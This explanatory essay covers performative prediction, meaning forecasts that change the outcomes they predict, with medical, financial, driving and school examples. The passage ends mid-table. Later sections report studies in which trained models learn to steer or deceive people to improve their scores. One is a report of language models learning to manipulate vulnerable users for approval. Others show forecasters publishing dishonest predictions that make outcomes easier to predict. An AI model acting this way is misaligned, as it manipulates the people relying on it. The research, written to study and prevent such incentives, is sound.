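A common measure of accuracy for such models is the AUC, or area under the curve. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When a model gives only two forecast values, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher value and the share of deceased patients who had the lower one.

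Under the old policy, 60 of the 100 survivors had the higher forecast and 60 of the 100 patients who died had the lower one, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because 60 of the 80 survivors had the higher forecast and 80 of the 120 patients who died had the lower one. The mean squared error also improves, from 0.24 to 0.22, because the outcomes of the untreated patients are easier to predict.

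A calibration check would reveal a change, since only 20% of the patients with a 40% forecast survived. But the staff might conclude that the model was too optimistic and retrain it. The new model would predict 20%, doctors would keep withholding the treatment, and the forecasts would pass later checks.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the AUC can't fall in a case like this one, where the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival and doctors give it only to patients with the higher forecast. If doctors used to treat everyone, the patients with the lower forecast lose a treatment that may have helped them. If doctors used to treat no one, the patients with the higher forecast gain it. Either way, the gap in survival between the two groups stays the same or widens.

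They also proved that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to survival. Let $\mu(x)$ be the chance of survival in group $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be 1 if doctors treat that group and 0 if they don't. With $p_1(x)$ and $p_0(x)$ as the chances of survival with and without treatment,

$$\mu_{\text{new}}(x) - \mu_{\text{old}}(x) = [\pi_{\text{new}}(x) - \pi_{\text{old}}(x)]\,[p_1(x) - p_0(x)]$$

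If the same forecast is correct under both policies, the left side is zero. One of the brackets must then be zero too, so either doctors treat the group as before or the treatment has no effect on it.

A fall in accuracy can therefore be a sign that a model is helping. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. If doctors treat the high-risk group and halve its heart attacks, the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56, although the model has helped prevent 15 heart attacks. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might stop using the model.

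The meaning of a change in AUC depends on what the model predicts and whom doctors treated before:

| Patients treated under the model | Treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those most likely to have a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Those most likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those most likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
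| Those most likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

These are mathematical results for a simple case, in which the model sorts patients into two groups and doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated this case with a range of treatment effects, keeping only treatments that help on average. Some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and the harm didn't require the treatment to work very differently in the two groups. The simulations make the problem plausible, but they used no patient data and can't show how often it occurs. Hospitals have forecasts of this kind, such as the Manchester score, a tool for avoiding futile treatment of small cell lung cancer patients with a poor outlook.

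The harm comes from doctors' reaction to the forecast, but the earlier decision to treat every patient in the old records contributes to it. Those patients all had radiotherapy, so a 40% forecast was the chance of survival with radiotherapy and gave no information about survival without it.

### Stock returns after publication

Finance researchers have published many predictors of stock returns, such as a company's recent share performance or its share price relative to its accounting value. If a predictor works because some shares are too cheap, readers can make it stop working by buying those shares. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth $110 in a year. Someone who buys it at $100 will earn 10%, but if readers bid the price up to $105, later buyers will earn less than 5%.

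McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, looked for this effect in 97 predictors from 80 studies. For most predictors, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of stocks with the highest expected returns and short-selling the fifth with the lowest. (Short-selling is a bet that a share will fall.)

They compared three periods to separate two causes of falling returns. The first cause is statistical bias. Researchers try many variables and publish the ones that did well, some of which did well only by luck. Returns due to luck should disappear after the original data end, which was on average 56 months before publication. The second cause is trading by people who learn about the predictor, most of whom should start after publication.

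| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall from the original period |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | 0.582% | |
| After the data end, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls come from a regression, so they differ slightly from the 31% and 55% that the averages imply. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 26 percentage points of the fall to statistical bias and at least 32 to trading by readers. They treat the 26 as a maximum because some traders see a paper and act on it before publication, which lowers returns early.

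The 32-point figure is less secure as a minimum. Trading also became cheaper and hedge funds more common over these decades, so returns might have fallen anyway. That would reflect changed rules, not reactions to a forecast. When McLean and Pontiff removed changes that affected all predictors in the same month, the total fall was still 53%, but the fall before publication was now 31%, which leaves about 22 points for publication.

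Short sellers' behaviour supports the trading explanation. In the original periods, they bet slightly more against the stocks that a predictor marked as poor than against those it marked as good. After publication, this gap was about three times as large. Predictors that relied on stocks with high trading costs also kept more of their returns, as we would expect if those costs discouraged readers from trading.

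In McLean and Pontiff's estimates, the predictors with the highest original returns fell the most both before and after publication. For each extra percentage point of original monthly return, a predictor's return fell by an extra 0.53 points before publication and 0.55 points after it. The larger fall after publication is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that traders chased the largest profits. Publication seems to have lowered the returns of strong and weak predictors by similar amounts, and the larger fall for strong predictors could come from luck in the original data or from early trading.

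Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, made a similar comparison for 241 predictors in 39 stock markets. They found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the United States, and suggested that barriers to trading may keep other markets separate. Statistical bias could also contribute to the difference. Researchers discovered most of these predictors in US data, so lucky results could have inflated the earlier returns there but not in other countries.

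In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) raise a more basic challenge. They generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using economic theory. For each of about 200 published predictors, they selected the ratios that had predicted returns well over the same years. In later years, the published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the computer-generated ratios kept 51%. Since the computer-generated ratios weakened about as much, publication may not be the main reason the published predictors weakened.

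However, many of the best ratios measured the same things as published predictors, including corporate investment and share issues, so trading on the published predictors could have weakened similar unpublished ratios too. Luck also doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because of when the returns fell. The groups of ratios with the strongest returns from 1963 to 1980 lost none of that return on average from 1981 to 2004, and then their average return fell to about 40% of its original level. If the early returns had depended on luck, they should have fallen in 1981. Something in the market probably changed later, but Chen and colleagues note that other researchers have attributed the change to both the internet and academic papers.

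In the US data, published predictors lost roughly a fifth to a third of their original return in a decline that coincided with publication. Researchers still dispute how much of that loss publication caused.

### Forecasting other drivers

A self-driving car predicts where other road users will be over the next few seconds and uses those forecasts to plan its own movement. Suppose a driver is waiting to merge. If the car predicts that the driver will pull in, it slows and leaves a gap, and the driver pulls in. If it predicts that the driver will wait, it keeps its speed and the driver has to wait. Either forecast can cause the outcome it predicts, even though the driver never sees the forecast and reacts only to the car.

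Developers usually test these forecasts on recorded traffic, in which other drivers do the same thing whatever the software predicts. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of test with driving among road users who respond. The researchers trained several forecasting models on scenes from a traffic simulator and measured each model's average displacement error, the average distance between predicted and actual positions. They then used eight of the models to guide a simulated car among vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that reacted to it. Each model guided 50 drives per experiment, which the researchers scored for safety, speed and smoothness.

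A model's error on recorded scenes was not significantly related to how well the car drove. With the more advanced of the two planners (the programs that choose the car's speed), models with larger errors tended to produce better driving, though this could have been chance. Error measured during the interactive drives was much more closely related to driving quality.

Tran and colleagues calculated that the difference between recorded and responsive traffic accounts for 77% of the mismatch between forecast error and driving quality with the simple planner, and 70% with the advanced one. With the simple planner, letting the models predict several possible paths instead of one accounted for 70% of the mismatch by the same measure, so the two explanations must overlap.

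The time a model took to make a forecast also mattered. The table shows four of the models with the advanced planner. Higher driving scores are better.

| Forecasting model | Seconds per forecast | Driving score in real time | Driving score with ten times as long to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.771 |
| LSTM | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN, a neural network that uses road maps | 0.024 | 0.637 | 0.711 |
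| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 | 0.526 | 0.648 |

The constant-velocity model assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and direction. It produced the best driving in real time because it left the planner more time to plan. Giving the planner extra time narrowed the gap with the LSTM, and faster computers would presumably do the same. Computing time is therefore another reason, separate from people's reactions, why a more accurate forecast can lead to worse driving.

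The experiment's main weakness is that no real people took part. The simulator's designers decided how readily its road users give way, and that affects how much each forecast changes what happens next. Each correlation also rests on only eight models. The 77% is therefore good evidence that tests on recorded traffic can mislead developers, but it does not measure how strongly real drivers respond.

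Scores on recorded traffic no longer separate the best models well. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the top two models on a leading benchmark from the self-driving company Waymo differed by only 0.01 metres in average error. A centimetre matters much less than whether a driver pulls in or waits. The survey also notes that researchers have rarely trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, which would be a simple check of how well it predicts unfamiliar traffic.

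### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

A warning that a student may drop out is meant to prevent the outcome it predicts. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, family income and school size. The system labeled about 11% of students high-risk each year, and the state recommended that schools help those students first.

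*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked the forecasts for about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of those labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk. The AUC was 0.80.

The forecasts ranked students well but understated everyone's chances of graduating. For example, about 80% of white students with a forecast of about 35% graduated. Warnings that helped students graduate would produce errors in this direction, but the estimated effect of the labels is far too small to explain a 45-point gap.

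To estimate that effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose scores were just above and just below the cut-off for a label. These students had almost the same forecast risk, so a jump in graduation rates at the cut-off would probably be due to the label. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

| Change in label | Students close to the cut-off | Effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
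|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect. But the study could also have missed a useful effect, since the width of the second interval implies that a study of this size would reliably detect only effects of about 10 points or more. A gain of 4.8 points is about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. If every high-risk student gained that much, about 340 more students would graduate on time each year, out of roughly 65,000.

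*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that schools received no set instructions for acting on the forecasts and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. This makes the result harder to explain, because the estimate can't separate schools that did nothing from schools whose help didn't work. About a third of districts didn't regularly log on to see the forecasts, but that doesn't explain the weak result, because Perdomo and colleagues excluded districts that weren't using the system.

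Two earlier randomised trials of similar systems also found little short-term effect. One involved 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in the schools with a warning system, but suspensions and low grades had not. The schools also had trouble putting the system into practice. The second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

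More accurate forecasts might not have helped much either. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on school and district data alone, and another that also used data on individual students. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 68% of the first model's group and 61% of the second's graduated on time. The second model found more students who would not graduate on time, but if extra help raises each student's chance of doing so by the same 5 percentage points, helping either group would produce the same number of additional on-time graduates.

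No trial has tested the assumption of equal benefit. The students on the school-based list had better test scores and attendance, so they might have needed less help to graduate. But a school-based list overlooks struggling students at successful schools. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that Wisconsin's main difficulty was finding help that works, because identifying the students who needed it was already fairly easy.

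### What makes reactions strong or weak?

The finance and school effects are similar in relative size. Publication may have removed a fifth to a third of a predictor's return. About 17% of students with a moderate-risk label failed to graduate on time, so a gain of 4.8 percentage points in on-time graduation would prevent more than a quarter of those failures. The finance estimate is much more precise, partly because the researchers had decades of monthly returns. The driving percentages aren't comparable because they measure how well two scores agree, not how much road users changed their behaviour.

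The size of the effect seems to depend most on whether people can act on the prediction. A doctor who follows a cut-off can give or withhold a treatment the same day, and a trader can buy a share in seconds, but a school counsellor may agree with a warning and have no tutor to offer. The available action also determines the direction of the effect. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a warning that a patient may soon be readmitted to hospital can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission. They contrast this with a forecast of death, which can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and so cause the death.

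High stakes strengthen the reaction to a prediction only if the people affected can respond. Dropping out can shape the rest of a student's life, but the student may be unable to fix the problems behind it. Traders can act on a prediction, and they have a reason to as long as the expected profit exceeds the cost of trading.

A shared forecast can have a large effect even when each person's response is tiny. Thousands of investors, for example, can read the same paper and buy the same shares. McLean and Pontiff found that a predictor's returns moved with those of other unpublished predictors before it was published, and with those of published predictors afterwards. This is what we would expect if the same traders were using all the published predictors. Route guidance might work similarly. In the earlier example, drivers fill a road because they were all told it would be empty, though any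 one of them would hardly change the traffic. That example is an illustration, not a measured effect.

Researchers can detect a reaction more easily when it happens quickly. A driver responds to a braking car within seconds, so a test in responsive traffic captures the effect almost immediately. Other reactions take years to measure. The fall in stock returns was largest in the third and fourth years after publication, and an eighth-grader's graduation is at least four years away. A slow reaction can still be strong, but it is harder to detect because more of the other conditions will have changed by the time the outcome is known.

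A forecast has a negligible effect if the people who read it would have done the same thing without it, even when they are able to act on it.

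## Can a forecaster rewarded for accuracy learn to steer people?

Some researchers worry that a forecaster trained for accuracy could learn to influence people so that their behaviour becomes easier to predict. The argument runs as follows:

1. People act on forecasts, so forecasts change outcomes.
2. Training rewards a forecaster for accuracy.
3. Some forecasts lead to outcomes that are easier to predict.
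4. Training therefore favours those forecasts.

The first premise holds wherever readers can act on the forecast, and the second holds for nearly all forecasting models. The third is sometimes true, as when a forecast of 78 m³/s had a lower expected error than an honest forecast of 80. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) studies yes-or-no outcomes and finds that minimising error while accounting for the forecast's influence on the outcome can favour more biased forecasts and push the average outcome towards an extreme.

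A forecaster rewarded for accuracy doesn't necessarily learn to steer people. Training can favour a forecast for its effect on people only if that effect changes the forecaster's training score, and often it doesn't.

### Which kinds of training reward steering?

Ordinary training treats the recorded outcomes as fixed, so it rewards a model for fitting them but not for changing them through people's reactions to its predictions.

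When the growers' pumping makes the chance of a low river $0.05 + 0.9q$ for a published chance of $q$, retraining on each new batch of outcomes leads to a forecast of 50%, the least accurate one possible. If a company instead tries ten versions of a model on ten such rivers and keeps the version with the lowest error, it will probably keep one that announces nearly 0% or nearly 100%, because the expected squared error is then about 0.05 instead of 0.25. Those two forecasts are equally accurate, so the company could easily choose the one near 100%, which leaves the river low in 95 years out of 100.

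| Training method | Does it reward steering? |
|---|---|
| Fitting a model once to old records | No, because the outcomes came before the forecasts |
| Retraining on new outcomes treated as fixed | Not directly, although the forecasts still change the data |
| Using several versions and keeping the most accurate | Yes, if each version affects its own outcomes |
| Reinforcement learning with scores from after people react | Yes, if the score reflects the forecast's effect |

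In reinforcement learning, a model tries different outputs, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) adds that competition between companies could select for steering, just as deliberate trials could. A model could also steer if it searched for the forecast with the best expected score, however it came to do so.

Some language models now learn from the outcomes of their own forecasts. Earlier projects that rewarded models for correct outcomes used questions whose answers were already known. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead picks about 500 questions a day about events due to be settled the next day, then looks up the outcomes, calculates rewards and updates the model. All three models trained with this system became more accurate.

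They didn't test for steering, and forecasts couldn't affect some of the outcomes, such as the day's highest temperature in Dallas. The model can also answer one question several times, with every answer scored against the same outcome. Comparing those answers doesn't reward the model for changing the outcome, but comparing scores across questions could reward it for that if people acted on the forecasts.

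### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built small tests to find out which training methods lead a model to exploit its influence on its own data. In one test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero. Predicting zero for both gives the lowest expected error in any single round. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the first and zero for the second gives about 1.25.

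Models trained in the ordinary way passed this test, with predictions that stayed near zero. Models often failed it under population-based training, which trains many copies of a model at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that made the dishonest prediction had lower errors later, so they survived. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

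In a second test, a program gained half a point by "defecting" but lost a full point in the next round as a result. The researchers had set it to count only the current round, so it should always have defected. Population-based training often produced programs that cooperated instead, even when it replaced programs after every round.

Krueger and colleagues think this happened partly because a program that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation is correlated with higher rewards. Q-learning, a common method that involved no selection among copies, also failed in three of five runs, in which the program cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Setting a learning method to disregard future rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that the program it trains will act as if only the current reward matters.

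Moving each copy to a different environment every round meant that another copy benefited from its behaviour. This brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training. With small populations and frequent replacement, programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

This remedy failed in a more complex simulation of news recommendations. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. The extra change appeared only in models with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker models couldn't exploit the opportunity to influence readers. Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated readers to change in response to articles, so the experiment can't show how much real readers would change.

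In a later experiment, Williams and Carroll trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, they learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The models were rewarded for approval rather than accuracy, so the experiment shows that language models can learn to influence people for a reward, but not that rewarding accurate forecasts would have this effect. A direct test would reward a model for the accuracy of forecasts that its readers act on, and compare it with a copy trained on questions about the past.

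### Why honest scoring rules can fail

A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. Squared error is proper as long as the forecast has no influence. If the published chance of an event is $p$ and the true chance is $q$, the expected squared error is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change the second term, so the best report is $p = q$. But if people react to the forecast, $q$ becomes $R(p)$ and both terms depend on the report. A dishonest forecast can then lower the error by making the outcome more certain.

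Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true chance becomes

$$R(p) = p - 1.5(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The table gives the results of some possible forecasts.

| Published chance of a run | True chance | Expected squared error |
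|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are honest, because each matches the chance of a run once it is published. But a forecast of 100% has the lowest error of any forecast. Publishing it makes a run 94.6% likely, whereas publishing the 10% forecast would have kept the chance at 10%.

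For squared error, the size of the dishonesty has a simple formula. If the lowest-error forecast is between 0 and 1, the slope of the expected error there is zero, which gives

$$p - R(p) = R'(p)\,(p - \tfrac12)$$

where $R'(p)$ is how much the true chance rises for each unit added to the forecast. When forecasts tend to make themselves true, the best-scoring forecast is further from 50% than the truth. When they tend to defeat themselves, it is closer to 50%. If each extra percentage point in the forecast moves the true chance by at most a tenth of a point, the error is at most 5 points.

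Other proper scoring rules have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there is a reaction function with only one honest forecast, and that forecast doesn't get the best score. For smooth reaction functions drawn at random under fairly mild conditions, an honest forecast that gives every outcome some chance almost never gets the best score.

They also proved that a scoring rule can elicit nearly honest reports if there are only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome. The rule then has to penalize the same error far more at some probabilities than at others. For example, a human expert might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two-thirds but only a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee reports arbitrarily close to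 honest.

In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions to the forecast, the report that scored best under squared error was, on average, a distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. Moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another produces an error of about that size. The reactions were invented, so the result doesn't measure how dishonest a real forecaster would be.

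These theorems describe the best-scoring forecast, which training may never reach. Retraining a forecaster as if its forecasts did not affect outcomes leads to an honest forecast if the retraining converges. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets with many small traders also come close to an honest forecast. For predictions with two possible outcomes, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) instead proposes a class of scoring rules for a model of prediction that includes audits.

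### Could a model trained only on the past still steer?

Training a forecaster on old records neither rewards nor discourages steering. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that the model's own predictions never affected its training data. The data therefore contain no examples that would teach it either to allow for its influence or to ignore it. Its behaviour once people start reading its forecasts depends on how it generalises.

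Hubinger and colleagues consider a very capable model whose stock forecasts account for people trading on them. It might search for a forecast that will come true once published, such as a forecast of a market fall that causes a sell-off. They fear that such a model would favour highly predictable worlds, which aren't generally good for people to live in.

A commenter on the forum post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* objects that developers make predictors by fitting them to past observations and extending the pattern, and that nothing in this process has the goal of making predictions match reality. A reply says that the model with the best fit may itself choose outputs for their consequences, because this kind of reasoning works on so many problems. Both are conjectures about advanced systems. The argument is weak for a streamflow LSTM, which receives weather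 and basin attributes and has no data on who reads its forecasts.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle", where an oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. On all other occasions the oracle's session ends with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

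$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a proper score for the answer $o$ and the outcome $F$. Only hidden answers can earn a reward, and a hidden answer can't influence readers, so the best answer is an honest forecast of what happens when nobody reads it. This proof assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the scoring system.

A forecast that is accurate while hidden can be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the forecast was published, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

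To decide how much water to hold back, a dam operator might need a forecast of the flood that would occur if no warning were issued. But training the oracle would mean withholding some real flood warnings, and it would learn only from the storms where they were withheld.

The method also fails if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle's best answer then has to account for people reading the second oracle's answer. Hubinger and colleagues raise a related objection, that other AI systems might predict the hidden answer and tell people.

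### Asking about different conditions

Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking a model to predict a world with no powerful AI systems, or a time before its forecast could have any effect, but they have doubts about both. A model might infer that people would ignore a useful predictor only if something very strange had happened, and then forecast that strange world. Questions about the past are safer only if the model treats them as being about the past, and relying on them limits what people can ask.

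Another approach is to ask the forecaster what would happen after each action a decision maker could take. The forecast then can't influence the outcome of a given action, but the forecaster has an incentive to influence which action people choose. Hudson illustrates this with an earlier example from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose plan A succeeds half the time and plan B a quarter of the time, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it forecasts honestly, the decision maker picks A and the expected score is −0.69. If it falsely says that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision maker picks B and never discovers the lie about A. B's outcome is easier to predict, so the expected score rises to −0.56.

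Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and subtracting the others' average score from each one's own. A forecaster then gains no advantage by steering the decision maker toward a plan that is easier to predict, because this helps the other forecasters too. Hudson proved that this method leads to the best action if all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition creates the required incentives.

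Hudson also tested the idea on small networks that predicted eight outcomes for each of eight actions. The training deliberately included the effect of predictions on which action was chosen. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the others, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Competition prevented this and reduced steering that a network had already learned. Competition still worked when the networks' predictions differed, as they would if the forecasters had different information. Hudson's proof doesn't cover that case, which would be usual outside a simulation.

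### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a predictor trained without any feedback from its effects on the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the training requirements. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset that separates direct observations from claims, so a false statement is recorded only as something someone claimed. Developers must not even choose between saved versions by comparing their accuracy in use. They can add later outcomes to a new dataset for a new model, but only as ordinary observations.

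If a forecast would change its own outcome, the predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible forecast. Separate code, which people can inspect, then decides which one to publish. In the bank example, 10% and 90% are both honest forecasts, so somebody still has to write a rule that chooses between the futures they lead to. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that asking the predictor to pick the better future brings back the problem of giving an AI the right values.

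Bengio and colleagues also proved a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any one level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If the share is one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most a thousand, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

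Those two numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that training that ignores consequences wouldn't favour such errors. The inequality is proved, but its usefulness depends on these arguments. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or interactions between several predictors. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet built the method for separating observations from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) accordingly treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection that needs checks on the whole system around it.

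Selection could also return outside the training process. If several companies sold such predictors and customers kept the ones that had been most accurate in use, customers would be making the kind of selection that Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to make. A predictor that happened to make its customers more predictable would have an advantage, even if every company had trained its model only on fixed data.

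## How should forecasts be made and scored when people will act on them?

Comparing a forecast with what happened can be a poor test if people acted on the forecast. Suppose a flood office issues 20 storm warnings, and 16 of the storms would flood a town if nobody did anything. A dam operator reads each warning and releases water early to make room in the reservoir. This prevents 12 of the floods, so only 4 of the 20 warnings are followed by a flood.

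| | If nobody had acted | After the early releases |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 20 | 20 |
| Floods | 16 | 4 |
| Warnings with no flood afterwards | 4 | 16 |
| Apparent share of false alarms | 20% | 80% |

An inspector who compares only the warnings with the floods will conclude that four out of five warnings were false alarms. If the releases had prevented all 16 floods, every warning would have looked like a false alarm.

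Retraining on this record teaches the model to stop warning:

1. The record contains 20 storms of this kind and 4 floods, so the retrained model puts the chance of a flood at 20%.
2. The office warns only when the chance is above 50%, so it issues no warning for the next 20 such storms.
3. The operator doesn't release water early, and 16 of the 20 storms flood the town.
4. Retraining on those 20 storms raises the estimate to 80%, and the warnings resume.

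Keeping all the past data doesn't solve the problem. The estimate then settles near 50%, warnings go out for about half the storms, and about half of all storms flood the town instead of a fifth. This happens because a warning that prevented a flood looks the same in a record of warnings and floods as a warning about a harmless storm.

### Forecasting the flow without the decision

One remedy is to forecast the flow that would occur without the operator's action, then add the action's effect separately. Researchers already test inflow forecasts for Californian reservoirs roughly this way, because opening a dam's gates doesn't change the inflow.

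Suppose the forecast peak without action is 120 m³/s, the gauge in the town reads 60 m³/s, and the operator's log shows that the dam held back another 60 m³/s at the peak. Without action, the peak would have been 120 m³/s, so the forecast was right. Repeating this calculation for each of the 20 storms would identify the 16 that would have caused floods if the operator had not acted.

The forecaster needs records of inflow, releases and withdrawals, and a model of how long the water takes to reach the town. Any action missing from the records becomes an error in the reconstructed flow. If farmers took another 10 m³/s without recording it, the gauge would read 50, the reconstructed flow would be 110, and a correct forecast of 120 would look 10 too high. Satellite data and fitted release rules can replace only some missing records.

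People living by the river also need to know the actual flow, so somebody still has to predict the release. The method depends on a water balance, and few other fields have an equivalent. A hospital, for example, can't add back the readmissions that its follow-up care prevented.

### A forecast for each possible decision

A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if someone makes a stated decision. For the same storm, the forecaster could predict a peak of 120 m³/s if the operator holds back nothing, 90 if the operator holds back 30, and 60 if the operator holds back 60. The operator can then act on the forecast without making it false. If the operator holds back 30, the forecaster is scored on the figure of 90, and the other two figures remain untested.

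If a bank forecasts a high risk that a borrower will default, it can raise the interest rate and so help cause the default. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest forecasting the risk at each interest rate. Customers could still change their payment habits to get a better score, which would make the old data misleading in another way.

To make conditional forecasts, a model needs past cases in which people made different decisions in similar conditions. Such cases are rare because operators release water early when they expect trouble. The table gives invented figures for 200 storms.

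| Storm | Early release | Storms | Floods | Share flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | 90 | 18 | 20% |
| Severe | No | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Mild | Yes | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Mild | No | 90 | 9 | 10% |

Early releases greatly reduce flooding in both kinds of storm. But if the data omit severity, they show floods in 18 of the 100 storms with an early release and 17 of the 100 without one, and a model trained on them would predict that releasing water makes no difference. Adding severity to the data fixes this, but the forecaster may have no record of it if the operator judged severity from a phone call to a colleague upstream.

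### Recording the forecast and the response

A useful log would contain the forecast as published, who received it and when, what they did, and the outcome. Many organisations keep only the inputs and the outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) note in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that benchmark datasets rarely include the forecasts in use when the data were collected.

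With the forecasts on record, an analyst can train a second model that takes both the original inputs and the published forecast, and predicts the outcome. The aim is to estimate

$$M(x, F) = E[Y \mid X = x, \text{do}(F)]$$

Here $x$ stands for the inputs, such as the weather, $F$ for the forecast and $Y$ for the outcome. $\text{do}(F)$ means that somebody sets the forecast to $F$, regardless of what the forecaster would normally have published given the weather. An analyst who knows $M$ can work out the effects of a new forecasting model before anyone uses it.

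Ignoring the old forecasts adds error, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculated for a simple case. If each unit of forecast changes the outcome by $\alpha$, a model trained only on inputs and outcomes has an extra squared error of $\alpha^2$ times the mean squared difference between the old and new forecasts. If an operator holds back half the forecast, switching from a forecast of 120 m³/s to one of 80 m³/s adds a squared error of 0.25 × 40², or 400, which corresponds to an error of 20 m³/s.

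### When past data can reveal a forecast's effect

Even a complete log may not be enough to predict what would happen under a different forecast. Let $x$ be the peak that a storm would cause without action, and suppose the forecaster has always published exactly $x$. The operator holds back half the forecast, so every recorded peak is half of $x$. At least three explanations fit these records, but they imply different outcomes if the forecaster publishes 80 for a storm with an $x$ of 120.

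| Explanation | Formula | Predicted peak |
|---|---|---|
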